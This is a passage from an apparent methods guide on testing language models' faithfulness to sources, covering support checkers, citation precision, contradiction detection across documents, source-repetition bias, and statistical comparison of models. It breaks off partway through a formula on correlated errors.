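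Text matching works poorly for claims in the model's own words. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), a study of mistakes in AI-written research reports, told its annotators to search for paraphrases as well. Matching can still flag a claim whose numbers appear nowhere in the cited document, though it would wrongly flag "30%" if the document gives "12 of 40".

### Automatic support checkers

A support checker takes a passage and a claim and classifies the claim as supported or not, usually by comparing a score with a cut-off. It tests whether the claim is faithful to the passage, not whether it is true. It can be a large general-purpose model with a suitable prompt or a much smaller model trained only for this task. The best-known small checker is MiniCheck (2024), which was trained on synthetic examples and matched GPT-4, according to *GauntletScore* (2026).

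MiniCheck also compared well with somewhat later models. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), it had a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims) of 0.827 on about 3,000 human-labelled claims from biographies. GPT-4o scored 0.840 but cost much more. The standard test, LLM-AggreFact, combines 11 sets of documents and claims with human labels. The results in *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) average about 86 for MiniCheck, 84 for GPT-4o and 87 for o3-mini. The prompts for GPT-4o and o3-mini contained no worked examples.

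Scores vary widely between kinds of text, which the averages don't show. On six tests in *InFi-Check* (2026), MiniCheck's scores ranged from 72.9 to 91.0. In *FISCAL* (2025), the 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck judged 72% of one set of financial claims correctly. Training it on similar claims raised this to 87%, but added only four to six points on two other financial sets. A curator can't assume that the published accuracy will hold for an unusual kind of document.

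The most discouraging result comes from *PremiseCheck* (2026), a system that looks for factual errors in peer reviews by splitting each comment into premises and checking them. Its score is the percentage chance that it rates a randomly chosen erroneous comment as more suspect than a sound one, so guessing would score 50. With Jev, a recent commercial checker, it scored 63.0. With MiniCheck instead, it scored 54.0, lower than the 59.5 MiniCheck scored by comparing whole comments with the paper. One probable reason is that MiniCheck can't take a question along with the claim, so it checked every premise against the paper, even when the paper was the wrong place to look.

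Newer specialised checkers have overtaken MiniCheck. *GauntletScore* reports that in November 2026 models from Type-Safe (the maker of Jev), Cloudflare, Perplexity, Liquid AI and Bespoke Labs held the top five places on LLM-AggreFact. It also describes an experiment, *Jev-as-a-Judge*, in which a specialised model passed a claim to a frontier model only when it wasn't confident. On 495 claims the two models were statistically tied in accuracy, so passing claims on changed the cost more than the accuracy. But the two models made different errors, which suggests that a curator could run both and send the disagreements to a person. The curator could test this on a few hundred labelled claims.

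*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) points out that a measured rate of unsupported citations depends on the checker as well as on the citations, and that checkers disagree about individual cases. A curator can correct the total for the checker's known errors, as with any model judge, but this only improves the estimated rate and doesn't show which citations are unsupported. To find those, the paper proposes a flagging rule that catches a chosen share of them.

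Conformal prediction is the standard way to set such a rule. Suppose people have identified 99 unsupported citations, and the checker gives each a support score, where low means doubtful. To catch 90% of bad citations, the rule flags every new citation that scores at or below the 90th lowest of those scores. The 99 scores divide the range of possible scores into 100 intervals. If new bad citations resemble the 99, each is equally likely to fall into any interval, and 90 of the intervals lie below the cut-off. This works even with a poor checker, but a poor checker will also flag a great many good citations.

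### Citation precision and recall

*Citation recall* is the share of statements that their citations fully support. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. Here is a three-sentence summary of the wells documents, where A is the agency's report, B the newspaper article and C the university's report:

| Sentence | Cites | Which citations support it? |
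|---|---|---|
| In March, the water agency reported lead above the legal limit in 12 of 40 wells. | A, B | Only A |
| In June, a university team reported 9 of 60 wells above a stricter limit. | None | None |
| A newspaper said that a third of wells are unsafe. | A, B | Only B |

Citations support two of the three sentences, so recall is 67%. Two of the four citations support their sentence, so precision is 50%. Deleting the other two citations would raise precision to 100% and leave recall unchanged. Citing C in the second sentence would raise recall to 100%.

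Some claims are supported only by several sources combined. For example, "The agency found a higher share of failing wells than the university did" needs one source for the agency's figure and another for the university's. *CryptoAnalystBench* (2026), which tests long AI-written analyses, therefore uses a grading prompt that requires the judge to combine the cited sources before deciding. A program that tests each citation separately would wrongly conclude that neither helps support the claim.

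The second sentence in the table is true and comes from a document the model had, but the reader can't tell which document. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found the same problem in chatbots' answers. It compared claims in the answers with the pages the chatbots had retrieved, and found that a noticeable share rested on search results the answer never cited. This is the easier of the two failures for a curator to repair, because software can compare an uncited claim with everything the model retrieved.

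### The FACTS Leaderboard

In December 2025 Google launched the FACTS Leaderboard, which covers several of these skills. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes its four parts. Grounding tests whether a long answer stays within a supplied document, Multimodal uses questions about images, Parametric tests recall without search, and Search gives every model the same web search tool. The overall score is the average of the four. The data science platform Kaggle runs the tests and keeps some of the questions private, according to Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025).

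| December 2025, % | Overall | Grounding | Multimodal | Parametric | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 69.0 | 46.1 | 76.4 | 83.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1 | 74.2 | 46.9 | 63.2 | 63.9 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 69.6 | 44.1 | 55.8 | 77.7 |
| Grok 4 | 53.6 | 54.7 | 25.7 | 58.6 | 75.3 |
| o3 | 52.0 | 36.2 | 39.9 | 57.1 | 74.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.3 | 62.1 | 39.2 | 30.6 | 73.2 |

Grounding, or keeping to a document, matters most for curation, and the overall ranking is a poor guide to it. Gemini 3 Pro led overall but did worse on grounding than its predecessor, and o3 was poor at grounding despite being good at searching.

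In the grounding part, people wrote requests about documents of up to 32,000 tokens, such as summaries or questions, and each prompt includes an instruction to use only the document. Two model judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, then decide whether the answer is grounded. One unsupported claim fails the whole answer, so a model can score 74% even when nearly all its claims are grounded. For example, an answer with 20 claims, each with an independent 98.5% chance of being grounded, passes about 74% of the time. The judges also fail answers that are grounded but dodge the request, such as saying only that a company "faced challenges" when asked why its revenue fell in the third quarter.

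The judge models are the test's weak point. Cheng and colleagues compared them with human ratings of 320 answers, of which people considered 252 grounded and 68 ungrounded. The published precision and recall imply that GPT-5 flagged 115 answers as ungrounded, of which people agreed on only 46, and that Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 75, of which people agreed on 33. A judge that approved everything would have matched the human ratings more often than either (79%, against 72% and 76%), though it would have caught no ungrounded answers. The four models that scored best on grounding were the two judges and two other Gemini models. That may be a coincidence, and other OpenAI models did badly, but small differences in scores on this test don't mean much.

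The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter that follows AI benchmarks, reported that by March 2026 GPT-5.2 led on grounding with 76.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led overall with 67.7%. That overall score is lower than Gemini 3 Pro's in December, but Kaggle may have rescored or removed the older model, so scores from different dates may not be comparable. All of these models are older than the current generation.

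### Failing to find the source and failing to read it

FACTS Grounding supplies the document, but a chatbot that answers questions about the news has to find one first. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate finding a document from answering from it. Over two weeks in February 2026, they asked six chatbots with web search 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on same-day BBC reporting in six languages. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 95.6% correct, while GPT-5 got 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini got 69.0%.

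Three language models then sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause:

| Cause | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Search found nothing sufficiently relevant | 38.8% |
| The model used a related source with different details | 32.7% |
| Right information, but a malformed answer | 9.2% |
| The model overrode the evidence it had retrieved | 8.2% |
| Fact attached to the wrong person, organisation or place | 4.5% |
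| Right source, misread | 3.3% |
| Confused dates or outdated information | 1.8% |
| Dropped qualifier, such as "proposed" | 1.5% |

The first two causes, both failures to find the right source, account for 71.5% of the errors. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026) gives an example of the second. BBC Hindi reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors. A model asked about this found an English industry site with a figure of 10–12%, and answered 10%. A support checker that had only the industry site might well have passed this answer, because it was faithful to that site, though not to the BBC Hindi report. Such substitutions of one source for another help explain why accuracy in Hindi was only 79%, against 89–91% in the other languages.

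A curator who supplies the right documents avoids most of these errors. The last five rows of the table total 289 errors, or 2.3% of all 12,600 answers. The three classifying models all agreed on only 54.5% of the errors, so the counts for the smaller categories are rough, but errors in finding documents outnumber errors in reading them by too much for this disagreement to explain the difference.

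But the format probably makes the models seem better at reading than they are. Each question was about one detail and listed the possible answers. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the options from one day's questions, accuracy fell from 87% to about 70%. In HalluHard, where models wrote whole paragraphs, they often misattributed claims to real papers.

A citation also did not indicate that an answer was correct. GPT-5 cited a source in 97.8% of its answers and Gemini 3 Pro in only 84.7%, but Gemini was almost nine percentage points more accurate.

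A mistake in the question lowered accuracy far more. In one altered question, the researchers credited a 53% figure to the Heritage Foundation, though the article credited it to the Center for Progressive Reform. On 100 questions like this, Grok 4's accuracy fell to 70% and GPT-5's to 19%. Gemini 3 Pro spotted 80% of the false premises but answered only 55% of the questions correctly. A curator who asks a model to find "the agency's finding that a third of wells are unsafe" is making the same kind of mistake, and it is safer to ask what the agency found.

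### When memory overrides the text

A small share of the errors came from a model overriding its evidence, but supplying the right document doesn't prevent these errors. If one number appeared many times in the training text, the model may output it even when the passage gives a different one.

In one case from the news audit, a BBC article gave the length of the border between India and Bangladesh as 2,500 miles (4,023 kilometres). Suzgun and colleagues list as an error an answer of 4,096 kilometres, which is the usual official figure. Converting the article's figure to kilometres doesn't give that number, so it must have come from memory or from another page.

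An ordinary test can't detect the problem, because when the passage and the model's memory agree, a correct answer could come from either. The tester has to make them disagree:

1. Ask the model for a well-known number without any passage, for example the height of the Eiffel Tower, and keep the questions it answers correctly (330 metres).
2. Change the number in a passage about the subject, say to 350 metres, everywhere it appears.
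3. In a new conversation with search off, give the model the changed passage and ask for the height according to the passage.
4. Count how often it reports the new number, the remembered one, or something else.

Suppose the model knows 80 of the original numbers. When it reads the passages with those numbers changed, it reports the new number 72 times, the remembered one 6 times and another number twice. Its memory overrode the text in 7.5% of cases, and the two cases with another number are ordinary reading errors. The wells documents wouldn't work for this test because no model is likely to remember how many wells a small agency tested. The best reply reports 350 metres and notes in the doubt field that the figure looks wrong.

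Recent evidence on how often this happens is indirect. Overriding made up 21% of Gemini 3 Pro's errors in the news audit and between 6% and 10% of the other models', but models classified those errors by judgement, without a controlled change to test them. Claude Opus 5's reluctance to follow reliable sources in the sycophancy experiment also suggests overriding, but those sources offered only bare suggestions, and a model told to report what a document contains may behave better. A curator will learn more by changing 50 of their own passages and testing the model on them.

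### Showing readers the evidence

If automatic checks miss errors, an interface can show people each claim beside its evidence and let them judge. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built one in *PaperTrail*. It splits a model's answer and the source papers into claims, links the ones that match, and highlights unsupported claims in the answer and relevant source claims that the answer left out.

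In a test of PaperTrail, 26 researchers and engineers at NASA edited AI-written texts about four papers on Mars exploration. Each person did one task with PaperTrail and another with an ordinary interface that showed the source passage for a highlighted sentence.

| | Ordinary interface | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Similarity of the final text to the AI draft (1 = no edits) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
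| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |

Participants trusted the model less with PaperTrail, but they did not edit its text more than they did without it. The differences in trust and usability were statistically significant, but the difference in editing was not.

The conditions of the study may explain much of this. Participants had about 20 minutes per task, the system was slow, and they hadn't read the papers beforehand. More than half mentioned the lack of time, and one wrote that they relied on the AI more because of it. But many curators work under similar pressure, so the result may also apply outside the study.

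The similarity score counts changed words, so it can't show whether people removed the errors that mattered. Correcting "caused" to "may have caused", for example, would barely change the score. A curator could test whether such a display helps by planting known errors in a draft and counting how many of them reviewers fix with and without it.

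## Evaluating comparison of claims across sources

A record can report every source correctly and still be wrong about how the sources relate. For example, a model might record a water agency's and a university's results accurately but wrongly add that the university contradicts the agency. Checking each result against its own source will not reveal the mistake.

### Five steps, worked on the wells

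A comparison has five steps. The curator converts names, dates and units to a common form, finds pairs of claims that might concern the same thing, labels each pair, traces which sources depend on others, and writes a summary that keeps any disagreement. Four labels cover most pairs:

| Label | Definition |
|---|---|
| Same | Each claim entails the other |
| Compatible | The claims concern the same thing, differ, and can both be true |
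| Contradictory | The claims concern the same thing and cannot both be true |
| Not comparable | The claims concern different things, or the sources don't show whether they concern the same thing |

The difficult part of comparing claims is deciding whether they concern the same thing. *CLASH* (Sami, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a study of contradictions in workplace policies, counts two rules as contradictory only if both can apply to the same situation and no course of action satisfies both. A leave policy for faculty doesn't contradict a stricter one for temporary staff, because no employee falls under both. Factual claims need a similar test of whether they cover the same cases.

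The table applies the steps to the agency's report (A), the newspaper article (B) and the university's report (C):

| Step | Correct entry | Likely model error |
|---|---|---|
| Normalise | A: 30% above the legal limit, March. B: "a third", "unsafe". C: 15% above a stricter limit, June | Writes "above the limit" for both A and C |
| Find pairs | A–B, A–C, B–C | Misses A–B, because "unsafe" and "above the legal limit" share few words |
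| Label | A–B compatible; A–C and B–C not comparable | Calls A–C contradictory, because 30% is not 15% |
| Trace dependence | B took its figure from A | Counts A and B as two sources against C |
| Summarise | Both results, with their dates and limits | "21% of wells are unsafe", from adding 12 and 9 failures among 100 wells |

A sound summary would read: "In March, the agency reported 12 of 40 wells above the legal limit, which a newspaper rounded to a third. In June, a university team reported 9 of 60 wells above a stricter limit. The documents don't show whether the two teams tested the same wells."

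Mistakes in normalising claims carry through to the final result. *Time as Structure* (2026) describes a detector for conflicting dates and periods in legal documents. It found all five planted conflicts in the set its developers worked with, but only one of four in a new set. All three misses began before the comparison step. The system never extracted one of the events, and it named another in Dutch on one run and in English on the next.

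### Why most flagged contradictions can be false alarms

Contradictions are rare among all pairs of claims, so even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. A record with 200 claims has 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 pairs. Suppose 40 are contradictory, and a detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. It finds 36 of the 40 contradictions and wrongly flags 1% of the other 19,860 pairs, or about 199. Only 36 of its 235 flags are correct, a precision of 15%. For half of the flags to be correct, the detector would need a specificity of about 99.8%.

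The usual remedy is to discard pairs that clearly concern different things before running the detector. Suppose a cheap filter keeps 638 pairs, including 38 of the 40 contradictions:

| | Pairs checked | Contradictions found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, 99% specificity | 19,900 | 36 | 199 | 15% |
| Filter, 99% specificity | 638 | 34 | 6 | 85% |
| Filter, 90% specificity | 638 | 34 | 60 | 36% |

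The row with 90% specificity is the more realistic of the two filtered cases. Much of a detector's accuracy across all pairs comes from easy ones, such as a lead measurement matched with the name of the agency's director, and the filter removes these. If all 199 false alarms came from pairs that pass the filter, precision would stay at 15% and the filter would only save computing time.

Measured error rates depend heavily on the kind of pair. In *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a model judge wrongly flagged 11% of pairs in which the evidence supported the claim and 31% of pairs in which it was inconclusive. Similarity filters also miss some real contradictions. On contradictions from Wikipedia, 84% of the pairs were similar enough to pass the filter and the judge recognised 67%, so the two together would have caught about 60%.

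To measure this loss, a curator can plant contradictions in varied wording and count how many pass the filter. Reading a few discarded pairs is less informative because it can't rule out many missed contradictions. If people check 300 of the 19,262 discarded pairs at random and find no contradictions, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is still about 1% (3 divided by the sample size), or about 193 undetected contradictions.

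Sami and colleagues' system shows how a filter can miss fewer contradictions. One of their collections, a local government's personnel policies, has 1,755 clauses, or about 1.5 million pairs. A model first adds a sentence to each clause explaining what it does and whom it covers. Software then turns each clause into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and looks for its 25 best matches. A plain search for similar text can rank a contradicting clause too low, so the model also writes a hypothetical contradiction of each clause, and the software favours matches that resemble it. About 31,000 pairs remain. A small model discards those with no plausible conflict, and the final check of each remaining pair includes the five clauses on either side of each clause in the pair.

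With the added sentences, the search found 98% of contradictions, up from 74%. Precision after the small model's screening was only 9% to 36%, so the final check matters. Including the surrounding clauses in that check cut false alarms from 29 to 5, because policies often state a rule in one clause and its exception in the next. The complete system had an F1 between 0.84 and 0.92. In matched comparisons, classifying pairs without context or asking a model to find contradictions in whole documents reached at most 0.34.

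For the two collections of personnel policies, however, the researchers wrote the contradictions themselves, 100 in one and 50 in the other. Real contradictions seem much rarer. When Sami and colleagues ran the system on unaltered policies, they confirmed three in a university's regulations and two among the 2,449 clauses of a federal personnel manual. With so few to find, a curator would probably see a larger share of false alarms than the F1 scores suggest.

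### Real contradictions in Wikipedia

In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) estimated how often real contradictions occur. They sampled 700 facts from English Wikipedia and had CLAIRE, a system built on a language model, search the rest of the encyclopedia for evidence against each one. CLAIRE flagged 44 facts, and people confirmed 23. At least 3.3% of facts seem to contradict something else in Wikipedia, with a 99% confidence interval from 1.6% to 5.0%. Just over half of the flags were correct, partly because CLAIRE compared each fact only with passages that a search had found relevant.

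Random sampling yields too few contradictions for a benchmark, so the researchers extracted 89,300 facts from Wikipedia's most important articles and kept only the 1,880 for which a search found possible counter-evidence. People then checked these facts against their source paragraphs, and the 955 that remained make up WikiCollide. Of these, 35% are inconsistent. On the test half, CLAIRE gave an inconsistent fact a higher score than a consistent one 75.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Its accuracy was 69.3%, only ten points better than always answering "consistent". The filter had removed the easy cases, and CLAIRE ran on GPT-4o, so current systems may do considerably better.

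Numbers accounted for 55% of the contradictions, and in 23% the two values differed by one, often in a year. CLAIRE's false alarms often came from different people with the same name, acceptable rounding, and figures from different dates. CLAIRE also sometimes treated one person's belief as contradicting another's. A model that called A and C contradictory would be making the same mistakes. Software could catch many of them by checking that the name, date and unit match before passing a pair to a reviewer.

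Despite CLAIRE's errors, its highlights helped eight experienced Wikipedia editors find 65% more contradictions per hour than search engines and other tools of their choice did.

### Kinds of disagreement

Sources can contradict each other because the facts changed, because experts disagree, or because one source is wrong. For *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (2025), Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues collected 458 questions and retrieved about nine web pages for each. Two annotators labelled how the pages related to each other and settled their disagreements, and a third reviewed the labels.

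| Relation between the pages | Questions | What a good answer does |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | Answers directly, without adding doubt |
| Complementary information | 115 | Combines the partial answers |
| Conflicting opinions or research results | 115 | Describes the debate neutrally |
| Outdated information | 62 | Gives the latest figure |
| Misinformation | 5 | Ignores the false source |

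Under this scheme, the agency's and university's results are complementary, because one person could accept both. The scheme's categories for opinions, outdated information and misinformation all fall under "contradictory" in the procedure above, so a record should give the reason next to that label. Unlike a chatbot, a curator can't ignore an outdated or false source. If the agency revises its count from 12 wells to 11, the record should keep both figures with their dates, since someone may already have cited the old one.

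The best of five models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, identified the relation correctly for 65.3% of questions. Always answering "no conflict" would have scored 35%. Models had the most trouble with conflicting opinions. When Gemini 2.5 Flash answered these questions directly, with its thinking mode on, a model judge accepted only 36.2% of its answers. Most of the wrong answers that Cattan and colleagues examined gave one side's view or leaned heavily towards it. When the model named the type of conflict before answering, the judge accepted 73.3%. The same change lowered the score slightly on questions without a conflict, from 78.4% to 74.7%. These models are from 2025, but the improvement suggests that curators should have the model label a pair before writing about it.

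### When one source repeats another

News outlets often reuse material from other sources, as B does. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked 18.9% to a near-copy at another outlet. In a labelled sample of 150 linked pairs, 52 carried the same news agency story, 40 came from papers with the same owner, and 22 were other licensed material. Another 27 were false matches caused by shared text such as login pages.

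They also tested how copies affect model judges. Each judge read reports of 80 false claims about invented people and decided whether each claim was true:

| Share of false claims accepted | One report | Three copies | Three copies, with a note that they reprint one story | Three reports in different words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
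| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

The judges had no way to know the truth, and they accepted true claims about invented people nearly as often. The important result is therefore how much acceptance changed when the reports added no evidence. Copies strongly influenced the two small models, which also ignored the note. Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rose from 64% to 76%, which was not statistically significant, but the model overreacted to the note. It accepted most single reports but then none of the reprints, even though three reprints of a story are as good as one report. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) warns of a related effect, in which an instruction to discount copies also weakens evidence that isn't a copy.

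Software often misses copies that have been reworded. Metales and colleagues used a detector that linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals, but none of the 200 articles that a language model had rewritten. A second method, which looks for names missing from an earlier report, caught most of the language-model rewrites but only 17% of articles that journalists had based on a shared source. Both methods could easily miss B, which shares little wording with A. B's citation of the agency is a more reliable clue, so the extraction step must keep it.

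The closest test to this situation comes from medicine, where one trial can produce several papers. The Cochrane Handbook, a standard guide to systematic reviews, tells reviewers to link all reports of a study while keeping the useful information from each. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do this. In one case, the first document was the main report of STRIVE, a trial of a migraine drug, and the second was either a later analysis of STRIVE or the report of a separate trial, ARISE.

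When asked directly which paper came from an independent trial, GPT-5.5 was right in all ten attempts. When asked instead to weigh the evidence, it wrongly marked the later STRIVE paper as independent corroboration in all five attempts. The same happened with two other treatments. The model could recognise the papers' shared origin but didn't take it into account when weighing the evidence. Similarly, models leave errors uncorrected during routine tasks but correct them when asked.

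In each of two further cases, giving the model trial identifiers and telling it to combine evidence by trial reduced the error from four attempts in five to none. GPT-5.5 still counted the independent trial as additional evidence. There were only five cases in total, since repeated attempts on one case mainly measure consistency, and other models gave mixed results. A curator can still easily copy this fix by asking where each figure came from as a separate question, storing the answer in a field, and having software count origins instead of documents.

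### Which source a model favours

When sources contradict each other, a model may choose between them for a bad reason. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models two tables that disagreed about an invented person, place or thing, and asked which value was right. The models generally favoured government agencies most, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. But when a social media user's table appeared twice under the same username, every model switched to favouring it over the government's.

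Repeated text influenced the models far more than a real majority of sources did. When two different users vouched for a single table, the models mostly still preferred the government. Telling the models to ignore simple repetition weakened its effect but usually didn't restore the original ranking. Most models rarely chose "can't be answered" when they had that option, although nothing in the prompt could settle the question.

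These models are fairly old, and Schuster and colleagues measured which answers they chose without any reasoning. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most models do discount exact repetitions to some degree. Paraphrases may be harder to discount. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026), distinct documents influenced Llama 3.1 70B more than paraphrases of one document did, but the paraphrases sometimes influenced some smaller models more.

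The order of documents also affects which source models trust, but the effect varies. *The SMeL Test* (2025) found that Llama models trusted earlier sources more, GPT-4o often trusted the last one, and Gemma models and o3-mini were usually unaffected. In *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026), nearly all models were more accurate when the correct source came later. The same study found that Qwen3 models favoured numbers over text, while Llama and Mistral models relied more on text.

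Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, tested newer models on party positions in the 2025 German and Dutch elections. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash answered questions about a party's position using a short passage of evidence. The researchers then changed the evidence, for example by removing it, making it vague, or adding a conflicting passage adapted from another party's position. Three model judges scored each answer for faithfulness, impartiality and whether its certainty matched the evidence.

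In the German data, the average score was 97% with clear evidence, 86% with none, 85% with vague evidence and 80% with contradictory evidence. The models probably handled contradictions less well than the 80% suggests, because that average includes impartiality, which averaged 98% overall. If impartiality stayed near that level with contradictory evidence, the other two scores must have averaged only about 71%. When passages conflicted, GPT-5.4 and Qwen often adopted the first passage's position and ignored the conflict, while Claude mentioned both positions without fully covering either.

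The preference for the first passage didn't appear in the Dutch data. In the German data, that passage usually stated the party's real position, so the models may have chosen it because it matched their training data, not because it came first. Peters and colleagues also did not have people check the judges' scores.

There is less evidence on whether models favour sources that sound confident. The preference for government agencies concerns a source's standing, not its tone. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* found that a statement's claimed origin changes how much weight a model gives it, even if that origin is unverified, but this also concerns who made the statement.

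A curator can test for these biases by making small changes to the input that shouldn't affect the label. In the wells example, the curator could reverse the order of the documents, add a reprint of B, swap the names of the agency and the university, or change "reported" to "clearly established" in one document. The model should still label A and C "not comparable" after each change.

### Summaries that keep the disagreement

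A model can label every pair of claims correctly and still omit the disagreement from its summary. *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (2026), a study of conflicting historical accounts, argues that standard summaries present a false consensus. If one source reports 15,000 casualties and another 1,500, a model that writes "about 8,250" reports a figure found in neither source. The study recommends reporting the discrepancy, but warns against presenting a demonstrably false account as an equal alternative.

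A prompt in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) instructs the model to give both versions of an important conflicting detail, with attribution, instead of "silently adopting the most widely repeated one". This helps only if the model can identify which document supports which position. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, models detected a conflict about 90% of the time but matched documents to the correct side only about 76% of the time. Some summaries that mention a disagreement may therefore attribute a claim to the wrong source.

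Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, avoid this by separating the comparison from the writing. Their system represents each document as a set of positions, then combines the sets by fixed rules. The language model only puts the result into sentences. Large enough models could do as well in a single step, but this varied between models, while the separate steps worked consistently. A curator using this approach would write the summary from the table of labelled pairs instead of the original documents.

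### Errors in the relations between items

Checking sentences one at a time can miss errors in how they relate to each other. A record could quote an agency and a newspaper accurately but wrongly say that the agency took its figure from the newspaper. In *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Boudourides (2026) uses "structural hallucination" for a mismatch between the relations in a model's output and those in a reference source. To test for it, Boudourides turns the output and the source into networks, with items as points and relations as lines, and compares them.

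Boudourides had GPT-4.1 mini reconstruct three reference works from memory. For 30 entries from the 1911 edition of Roget's *Thesaurus*, only 8.8% of the items in either the model's network or the original appeared in both. For 1,527 philosophers, the model did moderately well on citizenship but badly on who influenced whom. About 90% of the influences it named appeared in neither Wikidata nor DBpedia, two databases built by volunteers. When asked to list the publications that cited 50 papers about COVID-19, it returned 53, none of which matched the 638 in the reference database.

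These figures understate the model's performance. The prompt limited each list in the thesaurus to 10–20 items, while the real entries averaged 92 terms, so the model could not list a large part of each entry. Some of the missing citations may also be newer than the model's training data. In one example, the model named Franz Brentano as an influence on the philosopher Carl Stumpf. Brentano was Stumpf's teacher, but Wikidata listed only Bernard Bolzano as an influence, so its entry was incomplete.

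The experiment also gives only limited support for the idea that checking individual sentences misses structural errors. A fact-checker could find most of the counted errors, such as a wrong birth date or a made-up citation, one at a time. Boudourides acknowledges that the networks have similar shapes largely because of the prompt and the method used to build them. The model also had no sources to read, so the error rates don't apply to curation.

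Curators can still use this method by listing the relations between documents in the reference set, such as "cites", "corrects" and "uses the same data as", and calculating precision and recall for them as for claims. If 20 documents have 25 such relations and a model returns 24, of which 18 are right, its precision is 75% and its recall 72%, even if it copied every individual claim correctly. A reversed relation has to count as an error, because "B cites A" and "A cites B" lead to opposite conclusions about which source to trust.

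### Where tests are still missing

Few existing tests cover the whole procedure. Many either supply the pair or the relevant pages, so the model doesn't have to search for them, or use planted contradictions, which are more common and perhaps easier to find than real ones. Sami and colleagues cite a review of 46 studies of conflicting regulations in which 87% of the conflicts were synthetic. Abdurahaman and colleagues' RAND benchmark compares each claim with a single report. They recommend extending it to claims that span several documents, for example to find where reports agree or conflict and to track how recommendations change over time.

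A curator could build a test from about 20 small sets of documents like the wells example. With ten claims in each set, people would label 45 pairs per set, or 900 in total, which is feasible and leaves no pair unread. The sets should include reprints, corrected figures, studies that share data, and results that differ only in date or definition. The curator should score each step separately, giving the model the correct result of the previous step, and then run the whole procedure on the raw documents. If a model labels 90% of correctly prepared pairs accurately but only 60% when it starts from the documents, the curator should improve extraction and normalisation before looking for a model that judges contradictions better.

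## Choosing a model and re-testing it

Tests of extraction, citation and comparison give a curator several scores for each model, and often no model scores best on all of them. To choose, the curator has to decide how much worse one kind of error is than another.

### Weighing different errors

Suppose two models process the same documents, from which careful readers would record 1,000 claims:

| | Model A | Model B |
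|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 10 | 25 |
| Omissions | 80 | 30 |
| Cost if both errors are equally bad | 90 | 55 |
| Cost if an unsupported claim is as bad as five omissions | 130 | 155 |

B is better if the two errors are equally bad, but A is better if an unsupported claim is as bad as five omissions. If r is the number of omissions that are as bad as one unsupported claim, the models cost the same when

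10r + 80 = 25r + 30

which gives 15r = 50, so r is about 3.3. The curator doesn't need a precise value for r, only a view on whether it is above or below 3.3.

The value of r depends on what people will do with the record. A systematic review of a drug can reach the wrong conclusion if it misses one large trial, so r might be close to 1. In an encyclopedia, where readers quote single entries, an invented figure is much worse than a gap. One way to estimate r is to compare repair times. If an invented figure takes an hour to trace and correct and a missing claim takes ten minutes to add, r is 6. This estimate leaves out the harm an error does before anyone notices it, and people may never notice an omission.

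### How much of a difference is chance

A test covers only a sample of the material, so the measured error rates are partly luck. Suppose model X gets 4% of 500 items wrong and model Y gets 6% wrong. If the two models were tested on different items, the standard error of the difference (roughly, how far chance typically moves it) is

√(0.04 × 0.96 / 500 + 0.06 × 0.94 / 500) ≈ 0.014

or 1.4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from −0.7 to 4.7 points, so Y could even be the better model. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size, the curator would need about 1,900 items per model.

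Testing both models on the same items usually helps, because an item that both get wrong says nothing about which is better. X made 20 errors and Y made 30. If 15 of those errors were on the same items, X made 5 errors that Y avoided and Y made 15 that X avoided. The standard error is then

√(5 + 15 − (15 − 5)² / 500) / 500 ≈ 0.009

and the interval runs from 0.3 to 3.7 points, which favours X. If the models had shared only two errors, the standard error would still be about 1.4 points. Kelly and colleagues found that models tend to fail on the same prompts, so in practice the gain is often worthwhile.

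These formulas assume that the items are independent, which claims from one document are not. A model that misreads the heading of a table will get every figure in that column wrong. If ρ (rho) is the correlation between errors in the same document, and each document supplies m claims, then n claims are worth only

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

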